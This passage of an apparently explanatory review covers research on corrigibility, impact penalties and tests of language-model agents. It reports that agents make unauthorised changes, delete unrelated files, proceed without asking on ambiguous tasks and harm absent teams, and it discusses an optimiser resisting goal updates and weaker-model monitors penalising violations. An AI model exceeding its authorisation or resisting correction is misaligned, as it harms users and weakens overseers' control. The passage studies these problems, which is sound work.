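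In the model, the agent accepts every new proxy. A real optimiser might resist, because replacing a revenue objective usually means less revenue. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on keeping itself can be converted into a version that accepts updates. The agent can do as well with the new version as with the original, provided the world responds to both in the same way apart from the chance that someone updates the goal. Even an agent that accepts updates can do damage that a later correction won't repair. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before its reward function is fixed. They proposed their penalty partly to keep such corrections worthwhile.

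### Tests on language-model agents

Few researchers seem to have tried these remedies on language-model agents, and most existing tests use variants of them. The remedies are needed because an agent can complete a harmless task but, for example, delete unrelated files along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success".

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often 11 models made changes the user had not authorised, across 201 tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. The models did so in 15.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Although their instructions were to ask when a request was ambiguous, they went ahead without asking 38.8 per cent of the time on the ambiguous tasks. An agent uncertain about its objective in the way Russell proposed should usually ask.

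In a follow-up with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent but lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. In another experiment, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained models learned to ask on new tasks where the user's contact was ambiguous.

The closest test of an impact penalty comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games and scored each available action by how useful it was. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored the actions, and each action's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of the safest option. The size of the penalty rose after violations and fell after safe choices, so as to keep the violation rate near a chosen target.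 They ran one of the games ten times for 100 steps:

| How the agent chose | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful action | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| With penalty, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| With penalty, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| With penalty, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by over a quarter. But each copy of Haiku had instructions to watch for a particular problem, such as harm or dishonesty, and the system could check for violations after every step. The penalty therefore covered variables that someone had already named. The experiment did not test whether random auxiliary goals would protect variables nobody had thought of. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited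 to extremely rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compared a penalty with feedback. Its agents could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty on those favours reduced the harm rate from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, partly because the rate of favours of any kind also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic checks that reported errors further down the line seemed to help agents keep doing favours but choose safer ways to do them. The checks resemble revision during the work, but they change what an agent knows rather than its objective, and they report only the kinds of error that someone has written a test for.
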